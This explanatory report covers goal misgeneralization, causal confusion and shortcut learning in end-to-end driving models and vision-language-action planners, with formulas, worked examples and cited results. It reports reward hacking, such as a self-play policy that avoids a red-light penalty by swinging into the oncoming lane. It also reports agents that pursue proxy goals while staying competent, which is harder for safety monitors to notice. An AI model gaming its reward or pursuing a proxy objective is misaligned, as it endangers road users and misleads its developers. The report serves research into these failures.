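# Goal misalignment and emergent behaviour in end-to-end driving models and vision-language-action planners

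## What it means for a driving model to pursue the wrong objective

An end-to-end driving model is a single trained network that turns a car's sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and speed commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) does the same job but is built around a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, and it usually also writes text about the scene and the manoeuvre. These models learn to drive through training rather than from hand-written rules. Training adjusts the network until its output matches recorded driving or gets a high score. Goal misalignment occurs when the resulting behaviour serves a different aim from the one the developers intended. For example, a car might learn to go when the car ahead goes, which nearly always looks like obeying the traffic light. Emergent behaviour is broader and covers anything a model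 learns to do in training that no rule, label or reward term specified.

A car can run a red light without goal misalignment or emergent behaviour. The model may have learned the wrong objective, but it may also have failed to detect the light, which is a lack of skill. It may have copied the human drivers in its training data, some of whom run lights. Or the developer may have tuned the car to continue through a late yellow. These cases would look much the same on a dashcam video, but they need different fixes.

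### From separate modules to one network

The conventional self-driving system is modular. One component detects objects in the sensor data, another predicts how they will move, a planner chooses the path for the next few seconds, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. An engineer can read the boxes around vehicles, predicted tracks and planned path that pass between these components. The drawback, according to *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, is that developers tune each component to its own measure, such as detection accuracy for the detector and safety and comfort for the planner, so the system as a whole has no single target. The survey also notes that errors made early in the chain grow as they pass through later components.

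An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network, and training adjusts all of it at once. The network takes in camera images, sometimes laser scans, usually a navigation command, and often the car's ego status (its speed, acceleration, steering and recent path). It outputs a series of waypoints or the control commands themselves. In 1988, ALVINN already used a small neural network to produce a steering output from a camera and a laser range finder. Several of the strongest systems in the survey keep recognizable perception and prediction stages inside the model and train them jointly. Even so, it is harder to see why an end-to-end model chose a given path, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) identifies this lack of interpretability as one of the design's problems.

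VLAs are partly an answer to that complaint. Without language, according to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), a driving model offers no principled way to inspect its internal reasoning or to steer it with explicit commands. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, put the general design in one line:

a = H(F(x; θ))

Here x is the input at one moment, typically the images from six to eight cameras, perhaps a laser scan, an instruction in words such as "turn left", and the ego status. F is the vision-language model with its trained weights θ, and H is the head that converts F's internal representation into an action a. Some heads write the action out as text or special tokens, some compute coordinates directly, some score a set of candidate paths and pick the best, and some start from random noise and refine it into a path. In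 what Hu and colleagues call a dual-system design, the vision-language model produces guidance and a separate, faster planner draws the path. In all these designs a reader sees an explanation next to a manoeuvre, but separate tests are needed to establish whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the path.

### What the training formulas contain

Imitation learning starts from recordings of a human or expert driver. They form a dataset D of pairs (s, a), where s is the situation as the sensors captured it and a is what the driver did, often the path over the next few seconds. Training looks for weights θ that make the following quantity small:

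L(θ) = E[ ℓ(π(s; θ), a) ], averaged over the pairs (s, a) in D

The term π(s; θ) is the model's output in situation s, and ℓ measures the distance between that output and the driver's action. The formula includes nothing else, so a pedestrian enters it only as pixels in s, and a red light matters only insofar as the recorded drivers stopped for it. If ℓ is a plain distance, a half-metre error towards an empty verge gets the same penalty as one towards a cyclist.

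Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial, with a numerical reward in place of the recording. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write its objective as an expected sum:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

π is the policy, meaning the rule that picks an action in each situation. R is the reward for taking action aₜ in situation sₜ and ending up in sₜ₊₁. The sum runs over one drive, and E averages over the drives that the policy produces. Safety can enter this formula, but only if somebody writes it into R.

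Writing a reward function for safe driving is harder than it sounds. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the main safety standards for road vehicles contain no definition of safety that a developer could use as a reward. Knox and colleagues tried a simple check on published driving rewards. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking place. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher total. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 100 for a collision. A car that crashes after 500 metres finishes with 400 points, and the parked car has none. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the study's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds would have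 scored higher than staying parked. These were research rewards from 2021 and earlier, and one belonged to a racing game, so they are poor evidence about commercial systems today. But any reward that adds up points for progress can have the same flaw.

Lawful driving is also hard to specify. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) report in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, though a driving examiner can judge this at a glance.

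Neither formula explicitly includes safe and lawful driving. One trains the model to match the recordings, and the other trains it to collect R. Developers rely on safe and lawful driving being a good way to do these things, and it often is.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a planned path with a recording. The model receives the recorded sensor data, plans a path, and then receives the next piece of the recording no matter what it planned. The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between matching points of the two paths:

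ADE = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖

with p̂ᵢ the planned position and pᵢ the recorded position at the i-th of n moments.

Suppose a human driver goes straight ahead at 10 metres per second, and the car's position (metres forward, metres left) is recorded each second as (10, 0), (20, 0) and (30, 0). Plan A follows the same line a little more slowly: (9, 0), (18, 0), (27, 0). Its errors are 1, 2 and 3 metres, so its ADE is 2 metres. Plan B keeps the speed but drifts left: (10, 0), (20, 1), (30, 2). Its errors are 0, 1 and 2 metres, so its ADE is 1 metre. B scores twice as well as A, but on a road with lanes 3.5 metres wide, it has put the middle of the car across the line into the next lane, possibly into oncoming traffic. A stays in its lane and is only slightly slow.

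ADE also penalizes good driving that differs from the recording. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a turning lane. Merging now and merging a little later may both be fine, but only one of them is in the log. Sisask and colleagues list results for Gigaflow, an earlier driving policy trained by self-play, meaning RL in traffic made up of copies of itself. On recorded traffic scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo, Gigaflow had a large ADE of 5.87 metres, even though it reached 99.16% on its developers' own combined driving score, against at most 99.07% for the human drives in the log.

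In a closed-loop test the model controls the car, in simulation or on a road, and its actions change what it sees next. Suppose an imitation-trained model steers slightly too far right and ends up 20 centimetres from where a human would be. Careful drivers are rarely in that position, so the next camera image is slightly unlike anything in the training data. The next plan is then likely to be slightly worse, and the image after that even less familiar. This compounding error cannot occur in an open-loop test, because the recording puts the car back on the human's path at every step. Chen and colleagues conclude that good open-loop results are not conclusive evidence of better closed-loop driving, and they recommend closed-loop testing wherever a realistic version exists. However, a model that drives well in a simulator will not necessarily drive well on a street.

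Compounding error can make a model with a good objective drive off the road, so drift alone is a failure of skill and doesn't show that the model has the wrong objective.

### The coin experiment

The standard demonstration of a wrong objective comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward. The levels varied endlessly, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

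Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization. In new conditions, the agent stays competent but earns little of the reward R it was trained on, and behaves as if it were maximizing some other reward R′. R is the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. This report calls R′ a proxy objective because it matched the intended aim in training but can differ from it elsewhere. "Pursue" here describes behaviour, and the definition makes no claim about what happens inside the network. They count an agent as pursuing a goal if its movements are more probable under a model of a goal-directed system than under a model of a system that follows a fixed rule without a goal.

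A lack of skill looks different in the same game. Conference slides by Langosco and colleagues give the example of an agent whose view of the screen has the wrong contrast and whose abilities themselves fail. A badly written reward causes another kind of failure, in which the model scores well by doing something nobody wanted. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. The CoinRun agent scored badly on its training reward, which was correctly given only for the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both faults can occur in one system, when developers specify the goal imperfectly and the system then also generalizes badly.

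Training can leave such a fault in place because the fault barely lowers the training reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. Suppose the total reward is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is the share of training situations in which the proxy and the true goal require different behaviour. A policy that always follows the proxy can lose at most 1 in each of those situations and nothing in the rest, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. Training is never exact, so if it can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, the proxy-following policy is an acceptable result. For example, if the light and the car ahead call for different actions at one junction in 500, a model that always follows the car ahead loses at most 0.002 in average reward. The theorem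 shows only that training can end at such a policy; which policy it actually finds depends on what the network learns most easily.

The same reasoning suggests a remedy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agents went for the coin far more often in the test.

### What "objective" means for a model that only imitates

CoinRun has a reward, which defines an objective that the agent can get wrong. An imitation-trained driving model learns only from recordings, so one could object that its only objective is to copy them.

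The objective of the training procedure is distinct from the objective that describes the finished model's behaviour. The loss L(θ) is the training procedure's objective, and it specifies what the model should output only in the recorded situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is right, the model may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. These labels are the same throughout the training data but differ on code that fools engineers.

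Driving recordings leave a wider gap of the same kind. A model might learn to produce the path that is safe and lawful, the path that a typical human would take, or a path that depends on something that accompanied the human's choice, like the movement of the car ahead. Relying on such a cue instead of the cause of the expert's action is known as causal confusion. For an imitator, "objective" means whichever description predicts its path when the descriptions imply different paths. Calling that objective wrong also requires a standard outside the loss, namely what the developers and the traffic code require. A model that learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs is therefore an awkward case, because it imitated them successfully and the fault was in the data.

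The idea applies beyond RL. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) defines the failure for learning algorithms in general, and its companion post, *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, states that it can happen with any learning system. The post also acknowledges that some cases are hard to classify. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, would give advice on robbing a grocery store. It may have learned the wrong goal, or it may have given the answer the ratings rewarded, since the raters were told to put helpfulness first. To tell which, one would need to know how the raters would have scored a polite refusal.

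### Separating the proxy from the intended cue

To test whether a driving model pursues the wrong objective, researchers can find or build situations in which the proxy and the intended cue point to different actions, see which one the model follows, and check that it still drives competently.

To test whether a model is following the car ahead instead of obeying the traffic light, the tester needs scenes in which the car ahead runs a red light and scenes in which it stays stopped at a green one. If the model follows the car through the red light while still holding its lane, keeping a sensible gap and braking for obstacles, then the proxy objective of following the car ahead is the better explanation. If the model also wobbles or brakes for no reason, the unusual scene has probably just disrupted its driving, and the tester has learned little about its objective. The tester also checks what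 the recorded drivers did in similar scenes, to rule out a copied habit, and what the developer specified, to rule out a design choice.

In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it now and then, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens by making the coin invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. The coin evidently kept a little influence, so a proxy need not completely replace the intended objective. More than one proxy may also fit the same behaviour. The agent could have learned either "go right" or "go to the wall", so the researchers built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. The agent went through the wall in all 114 cases where it reached it, which favours "go right".

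Guesses about which proxy an agent will learn are unreliable. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on coloured shapes in different mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

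### Is this only ordinary failure?

Machine-learning systems often do badly when conditions change, so a reader may fairly wonder what objectives add to the explanation. A commenter on the companion post wrote that its examples "seem like capabilities failures rather than alignment failures". On this view, the system failed because the environment changed and it had no means of adapting.

Shah and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as a specific form of robustness failure, one in which the system remains competent. Langosco and colleagues argue that this makes it more dangerous than other robustness failures, because a competent agent can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one only causes accidents. A car that can no longer drive competently may stop or swerve, which a safety monitor has some chance of noticing, but a car that smoothly follows the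 vehicle ahead through a red light gives no such sign. The remedy also differs. The CoinRun agents could already jump and dodge, and it helped to train them on a small number of levels in which going right was the wrong choice.

The reply depends on behaviour in new conditions having some structure, which Brown and Young tested directly. They offered each of 108 agents all 276 pairings of 24 objects, though training had only ever rewarded one object at a time. They then gave each object a single score per agent and modelled the chance of choosing A over B as σ(score A − score B), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Scores fitted on three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time. If the agents had chosen erratically, accuracy would have been near 50%.

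These are small networks in toy mazes, however, and the companion post lists many attempts that produced no clean result. In one, the idea was that a language model accustomed to summarizing news might invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but overall the results looked like "weird stuff" rather than the competent pursuit of a goal. I would therefore assume that a driving model's bad behaviour is ordinary failure until someone shows that the model kept its skill and that its behaviour followed the proxy.

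### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour can arise without a wrong objective, and some of it is what developers hope for. The policy that Sisask and colleagues trained by self-play moved into the proper lane before turning in 127 of 128 constructed scenarios, although the reward had no term for turning lanes. The same policy sometimes avoided the penalty for running a red light by swinging into the oncoming lane, because the line that triggered the penalty did not extend that far.

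Other cases are harder to judge. Self-play without human data can produce driving conventions that Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call effective but "alien", meaning incompatible with people. Such a convention may be safe among copies of the same policy but becomes a hazard when the other driver is human.

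## Imitation learning that copies the wrong cue

A model that learns from recordings of human drivers is less likely to invent alien conventions, because it trains on human ones. However, the recordings show what the driver did and what the sensors picked up, but not why the driver did it, so the model is vulnerable to causal confusion.

### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two imagined models that have the same network and learn from the same recordings. Model A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both models match the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the indicator is on.

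In the recordings, the rule of braking when the indicator is on works nearly every time, because braking usually lasts a while and a driver whose indicator is on is almost certainly still braking. On the road, however, the indicator comes on only after the model brakes, so a model that waits for the indicator never starts braking, even for a pedestrian in plain view. Model B can't see the indicator, so it has to use the pedestrian.

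So extra input can make driving worse. Only some of the inputs cause the expert's action. But the expert's previous action affects what the sensors pick up next, so an input that does not influence the expert, like the indicator, can still carry information about the previous action and therefore about the current one. This correlation no longer holds once the model drives, because the previous action is then the model's rather than the expert's. Testing on recordings kept back from training does not reveal the fault, because the expert drove in those too.

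To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in five standard control tasks. In the three Atari games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. The average reward fell from 15.0 to −4.0 in Pong, from 80.9 to 24.8 in UpNDown and from 39.5 to 30.5 in Enduro, even though the added number should have been harmless. In Pong, the model with the number on its screen predicted the expert's moves in unseen recordings better than the model without it.

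They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A model that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely, so the difference in distance is the more reliable result.

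### Finding the cause by intervention

Recordings alone cannot in general establish which inputs cause the expert's actions, but an intervention can. If someone switched the indicator on and off at random, the expert's braking would not change, which would rule out the indicator as a cause. De Haan and colleagues built a method on this idea.

They begin by training one network to act as many different drivers. For n inputs they define a mask G, a list of n zeros and ones in which a zero blanks out the corresponding input. The network computes

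a = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where ⊙ multiplies each input by its zero or one. Training draws masks at random and compares the output with the expert's action. With three inputs, say the indicator, the pedestrian and the traffic light, there are 2³ = 8 masks, so the finished network contains eight policies. One of them ignores the indicator and uses the other two.

The method then has to find the mask that works. It can let the policies drive, record the total reward of each run, and fit a linear regression from masks to rewards. The regression estimates how much each input helped, so the method doesn't have to try every mask. Alternatively, it can ask an expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most. For example, when a pedestrian is ahead and the indicator is off, policies that rely on the indicator keep going while those that respond to the pedestrian brake, and the expert's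 answer shows which are right.

On the two simplest tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to identify the true causes and recover most of the lost reward. The Atari games needed 1,000 runs and an additional network that compressed the screen into 30 numbers. The Pong score rose from −4.0 to 11.6, compared with 12.3 for a model with the same compression and no added cue. The Enduro score regained only about half of its loss. Querying the expert helped on the simple tasks but not on the Atari games, perhaps because a model that agrees with the expert doesn't always earn a high reward.

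Testing the candidate policies by letting them drive is difficult with real cars, because some of them brake only in response to the indicator. They can be tested in a simulator instead, but the result then depends on the simulator. Expert queries have a similar drawback, since a developer cannot have a human driver approach a pedestrian just to record the response.

### Copying the last action

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input themselves, but driving data already contains this information. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue that imitators learn to repeat the previous action when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the model can easily recover past actions from its input. They call this the copycat problem.

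Driving meets both conditions. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) report that steering and acceleration barely changed from one step to the next in 68.8% of cases in 100 hours of driving from the CARLA simulator. Two consecutive camera images are often enough to tell what the car was just doing.

Suppose a recording contains 100 frames at a traffic light. The expert brakes for the first 95, while the light is red, and accelerates for the last five, after it turns green. The rule "repeat the last action" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 actions after the first frame. Its only error is at frame 96, when the expert starts to accelerate. But if the rule controls a car that is stopped with the brake on, it brakes at every frame and the car never moves. A model that responds to the light two frames late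 gets both frame 96 and frame 97 wrong, so its training loss is higher than the rule's, although it would pull away.

Real imitators show the same tendency. Wen and colleagues trained imitators on six simulated robot tasks, giving them two consecutive observations as input. They then tested how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. Imitators that were more predictable relative to the expert tended to earn lower rewards, and some that were trained to control a running robot never started to move.

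Chuang and colleagues tested a driving model more directly. They took recorded moments when the car was moving and the model chose to keep going, then replaced every past image with a copy of the current one. This made the car appear to have been standing still without changing the scene in front of it. The model switched to stopping in 40.88% of cases, although nothing in the scene required a stop. In those cases, it followed the proxy (what the car had just been doing) instead of the intended cue (the road ahead).

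### The car that does not restart

A driving model that sees no past images can still learn the wrong cue from the car's current speed. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a model on single images together with the current speed. A car that is stationary in the recordings is almost always still stationary a moment later, so zero speed predicts no acceleration. The model stopped too often and had difficulty restarting, which they call the inertia problem.

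"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" tested a driving model on NoCrash, a set of drives in the CARLA simulator that succeed only if the car reaches its destination in time without a collision. A failed drive counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data, and in most conditions the best results came from 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100. Additional hours mostly add more common situations, such as waiting, and relatively few moments when the driver pulls away.

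The expert in these recordings was a program with access to the simulator's internal state, and it always obeyed the traffic rules. The fault therefore did not come from copying bad drivers, which is a separate problem with human data.

As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues made the network predict the car's speed from the image as a side task. This encourages it to use visual signs of how fast the car should go, such as free space and traffic lights, and to depend less on the speed input. Some cars still failed to restart, but in a new town and new weather the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, though only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

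Training the same model twice could also produce different faults. Of two models that differed only in their random seed, one collided more often and the other tended to stop when there was no hazard. More than one rule evidently fits the recordings, and chance partly determines which one the model learns.

### Steering towards the next route point

A driving model can also learn a shortcut from its route instructions. Leading CARLA models in the early 2020s received target points, which mark the route along the centre of the lane at an average spacing of 30 metres. These models trained only on fixed recordings, without the artificially shifted camera views that developers often use to teach recovery. They still completed most of their routes, even though small steering errors would be expected to build up over the roughly 1.5 kilometres of each route. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving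 Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) attributes this to a shortcut based on the target points.

An experiment compared two versions of TransFuser, a widely used model that combines camera and laser data. One version received target points, and the other received only commands such as "turn right at the next intersection", which contain no positions. Each version was trained three times and tested in towns absent from the training data. The version with target points completed 84% of the route on average and had no route deviations, meaning wrong turns or departures of more than 30 metres from the lane. The version with commands completed 56% and had 0.86 deviations per kilometre.

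Jaeger and colleagues then forced cars out of their lane to see how they recovered. Models that were given target points planned paths that bent towards the nearest point. The expert always drives through these points in the recordings, so heading for the next one is an accurate rule. Following this rule also corrects accumulated steering error every time the car reaches a point, because the points lie in the middle of the lane.

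The rule fails when the next point is far away or round a bend. Suppose the road runs straight for 20 metres, turns left at a right angle, and has its next target point 20 metres beyond the corner. A car driving straight to that point would be 10 metres from the centre of the road at the halfway mark. Real bends are more rounded but cause the same kind of error. Jaeger and colleagues show TransFuser and another leading model, TCP, cutting turns at night and driving into the opposing lane. The road map that TransFuser produces as a side task was quite accurate, so the network had evidently picked up the shape of the road, and poor perception is unlikely to explain why its planned path didn't follow it.

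The network's design was partly at fault. TransFuser averaged its grid of image features into a single list of numbers before planning, which discarded information about where things were. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the averaging with a transformer decoder, which can draw on features from particular places in the grid. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated camera views to the training data cut these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre. The model still received the target points, but it became better at using the road as well. It still needs accurate points, which CARLA supplies, whereas a real map may contain errors. All of these tests took place below 35 km/h.

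### Hiding the past from the model

The simplest remedy for the copycat problem is to give the model only the current image. That helped in the Grand Theft Auto experiment, but one image does not show how fast other vehicles are moving, and Chuang and colleagues found that losing this information can outweigh the benefit. They compared several remedies on 100 CARLA drives in dense traffic, covering 25 routes in four kinds of weather. They withheld the car's speed from every model.

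| Training method | Drives completed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 |
| Current and past images | 34.1 |
| Past images, randomly dropped in training | 35.6 |
| Adversarial removal of the previous action | 31.2 |
| Extra weight on moments when the expert's action changes | 41.9 |
| Expert corrects the model's own drives (DAgger) | 42.7 |
| Separate prediction of the change in action | 52.0 |

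In Wen and colleagues' adversarial method, an encoder turns recent observations into features, and a decoder predicts the expert's action from them. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the same features, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove most of the information needed to predict the current one, since the two are usually similar. The adversary therefore also receives the current action, so the encoder only has to remove information about the previous action that the current action doesn't already reveal.

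This method worked well on simulated robots that received joint positions instead of images. On Hopper, one of these robots, the adversary alone raised the reward from 293 to 683, and adding a penalty on the amount of information in the features raised it to 1,086. The expert reached 1,780. The model trained with the adversary alone had about ten times the ordinary imitator's error in predicting the expert's next action, so a developer who chose between the two by prediction error would have picked the one that earned less reward. On images, however, Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement, and in the CARLA comparison the method did slightly worse than ordinary imitation learning.

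Chuang and colleagues' method, in the last row of the table, splits the network in two. One part receives the past images and learns to predict the difference aₜ − aₜ₋₁ between the current and the previous action. Knowing the previous action helps little with this task, so the features this part learns should mostly concern whatever makes the driver change course or speed. The other part receives the current image and those features, and outputs the action. In the test with copied images, the share of decisions that changed to an unwarranted stop fell from 40.88% to 16.18%. That is a large improvement, but the car still failed to complete nearly half of the drives in dense traffic.

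Most of the driving remedies that *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reviews also change the planner's input. For instance, ChauffeurNet randomly drops the car's past motion during training, and PrimeNet adds a single-image model's prediction to the input of a model that uses several images. The paper instead proposes using the model's perception results as a training signal for the planner, so that the planned path has to agree with the scene. All of these methods require the developer to suspect a particular cue or redesign the training.

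### The same past with a different destination

Causal confusion remains a concern. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) describes shortcut learning as an open challenge for end-to-end driving and says it is unclear whether the gains from adding language come from causal reasoning or new shortcuts.

One reason for the uncertainty is that ordinary recordings make poor tests, since what a car does next usually follows from what it has just done. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) built a benchmark of 9,096 scenarios in which the same past can lead to different futures. They took 3,888 recorded scenes from Waymo, kept the first second of driving, and added new destinations that the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight on.

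MTR is an imitation-trained planner that works from tracked positions and a map instead of camera images. It proposes six paths and normally follows the most probable one. In simulation, it reached the original destination in 51% of scenes but the new benchmark's destination in only 21%. That rose to 31% when it could follow whichever of its six paths came nearest to the destination.

These figures probably overstate copying. MTR does not receive the destination as an input, so some of its failures come from missing information. The benchmark also counts a car as stuck if it does not arrive, collide or leave the road, which would include a car that drove safely to the wrong place.

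Zhou and colleagues then combined imitation with reinforcement learning. A second network received MTR's internal features along with the car's state and destination, and learned by trial and error in simulation. Its reward included a bonus for arriving, a term for progress, and penalties for getting too close to other vehicles or the edge of the road. Arrivals rose from 31% to 50%, and the share of stuck cars fell from 45% to 1%. But collisions rose from 16% to 22% and departures from the road from 9% to 27%, so the combined rate of these two dangerous outcomes nearly doubled, from about 25% to 49% of scenarios.

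Changing the reward weights did not solve this. Multiplying the collision and off-road penalties by five reduced road departures from 27% to 24% compared with equal weights, but increased collisions from 23% to 27%. Reinforcement learning without the imitation features reached the destination only 4% of the time, so performance still depended heavily on imitation.

### Adjusting for the scene

Causal inference offers a way to discount a false cue without risky trials. Suppose the expert brakes in 80% of moments near a junction and 10% of moments elsewhere, whether or not there is a parked van. If 90% of the moments with a van are near junctions, the expert brakes in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73% of them. If only 20% of the moments without a van are near junctions, the expert brakes in 24% of those, so a model that learns the plain correlation will brake for vans.

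The junction is a confounder here, a common influence that makes two otherwise unrelated things occur together. Backdoor adjustment removes its effect:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Y is the action, S is the cue, and Z is the confounder. do(S = s) means that someone sets the cue to s instead of observing it. The formula weights each kind of place by how common it is overall. If 30% of all moments are near a junction, the result is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31% both with and without a van, so the van's apparent effect disappears.

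Real recordings have no label for Z, so Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) construct a substitute in *CausalVAD*. They run VAD, an existing end-to-end model, over the training data and sort its internal representations into clusters that stand for typical contexts (10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for moving road users). New modules use these contexts to correct object classification and to subtract the part of a representation that the context alone would predict. They then train the enlarged network from scratch.

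On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, the new model had an average displacement error of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.74 for the small version of VAD, and its planned paths had a collision rate of 0.11%, compared with 0.44%. About three quarters of nuScenes is straight driving, which can lead a model to treat going straight as the default. The original model's error was 0.75 metres on straight stretches and 1.07 in turns, while the new model's was 0.55 and 0.69.

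The evidence on shortcuts is more mixed. When Tang and colleagues set the speed input to zero, the original model's error rose to 6.94 metres and the new model's to 4.80. Both errors are roughly nine times their normal value, so the new model still depends heavily on the speed input. Some of that dependence is legitimate, because where a car can be in three seconds depends on how fast it is going now. The new model's advantage was clearer at an absurd speed of 100 metres per second, where its error was 6.01 metres, compared with 18.31 for the original.

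The correction raised the success rate in the closed-loop simulator Bench2Drive from 14.18% to 19.42%. DriveMoE, a model designed for closed-loop driving, reached 48.64%. So the correction removes only a small part of what makes the model fail when it drives. It also requires full retraining, and nothing guarantees that the clusters match the confounders that matter.

### Auditing a finished planner

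Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *CADET* that if a false cue accompanies the true one everywhere in the data, no statistic computed from the data can distinguish them. They therefore add a criterion from outside the data: whether an object could physically affect the car. Their method works on a trained planner without retraining it.

For each road user that the planner has detected, the method deletes its representation and measures how far the planned path moves. Dividing by the largest such change in the frame gives an influence I between 0 and 1. A separate calculation gives a physical plausibility ρ, which is high if the road user is in the car's way or on course to collide with it. The basic score is

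I · (1 − ρ)

with an increase for influence that varies between conditions such as weather. An object with influence 0.9 and plausibility 0.05 scores about 0.86, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the method flags it. Anything with a plausibility of 0.6 or more is exempt, however strong its influence.

Guo and colleagues first checked the method on 400 artificial scenes in which they had given a simple planner known shortcuts, such as braking for mailboxes. The method found 89% of the shortcuts, and 95% of the objects it flagged were real shortcuts. Flagging objects by influence alone was right only 34% of the time, because a car braking directly ahead also strongly influences the planner.

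An audit of SparseDrive, a trained end-to-end planner, used 81 frames from nuScenes. A physically relevant road user changed the planned path about 9.5 times as much as an irrelevant one, so the planner relied mostly on the right road users. However, the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical relevant one (0.046). This comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets the largest of many values against an average, but it does suggest that the planner occasionally responds to the wrong road user, even though its behaviour looks sound overall.

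Deleting the flagged road users while the planner runs had little effect. A stability index, on which 1 means that irrelevant road users do not influence the path, rose from 0.887 to 0.896. Displacement error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, which Guo and colleagues describe as unchanged, and the influence of relevant road users fell from 0.047 to 0.033. They did not test whether the car drove better in closed loop. So far, CADET is more convincing as a way to diagnose the problem than as a way to fix it.

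CADET's diagnosis depends on what counts as physically relevant. A child standing still on the pavement is neither in the car's way nor on course to collide with it, so ρ is close to zero, but a careful driver would still slow down. CADET could flag that caution as a shortcut. It also cannot detect a planner that relies too much on ego status, because it deletes only other road users.

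## Planners that score well while barely using the cameras

A planner can ignore every other road user and still match most recordings, because a car's speed and recent path largely determine where it will be a few seconds later. A car takes time to stop or turn, and on most stretches of road the driver has no reason to do either suddenly.

### Predicting the path without looking

The simplest prediction is that the car keeps its present velocity v, so that after t seconds its position relative to where it is now is

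p̂(t) = v · t

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from nuPlan, a large collection of recorded drives, that can be used to test constant-velocity prediction. A car is following a gentle left-hand bend at 3.71 metres per second forward and 0.10 to the right. After one second it has reached (3.53, 0.32), in metres forward and left, and after two seconds (6.79, 0.98). Constant velocity predicts (3.71, −0.10) and (7.42, −0.20), which are wrong by 0.46 and 1.34 metres, so the average displacement error (ADE) is 0.90 metres.

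Using the car's recent path improves the prediction. Over the previous three seconds, the car had accelerated to the left at 0.39 m/s². Assuming this continues, the predicted positions become (3.71, 0.10) and (7.42, 0.58), and the ADE falls to 0.52 metres. This calculation uses no camera image, even though the road is curving.

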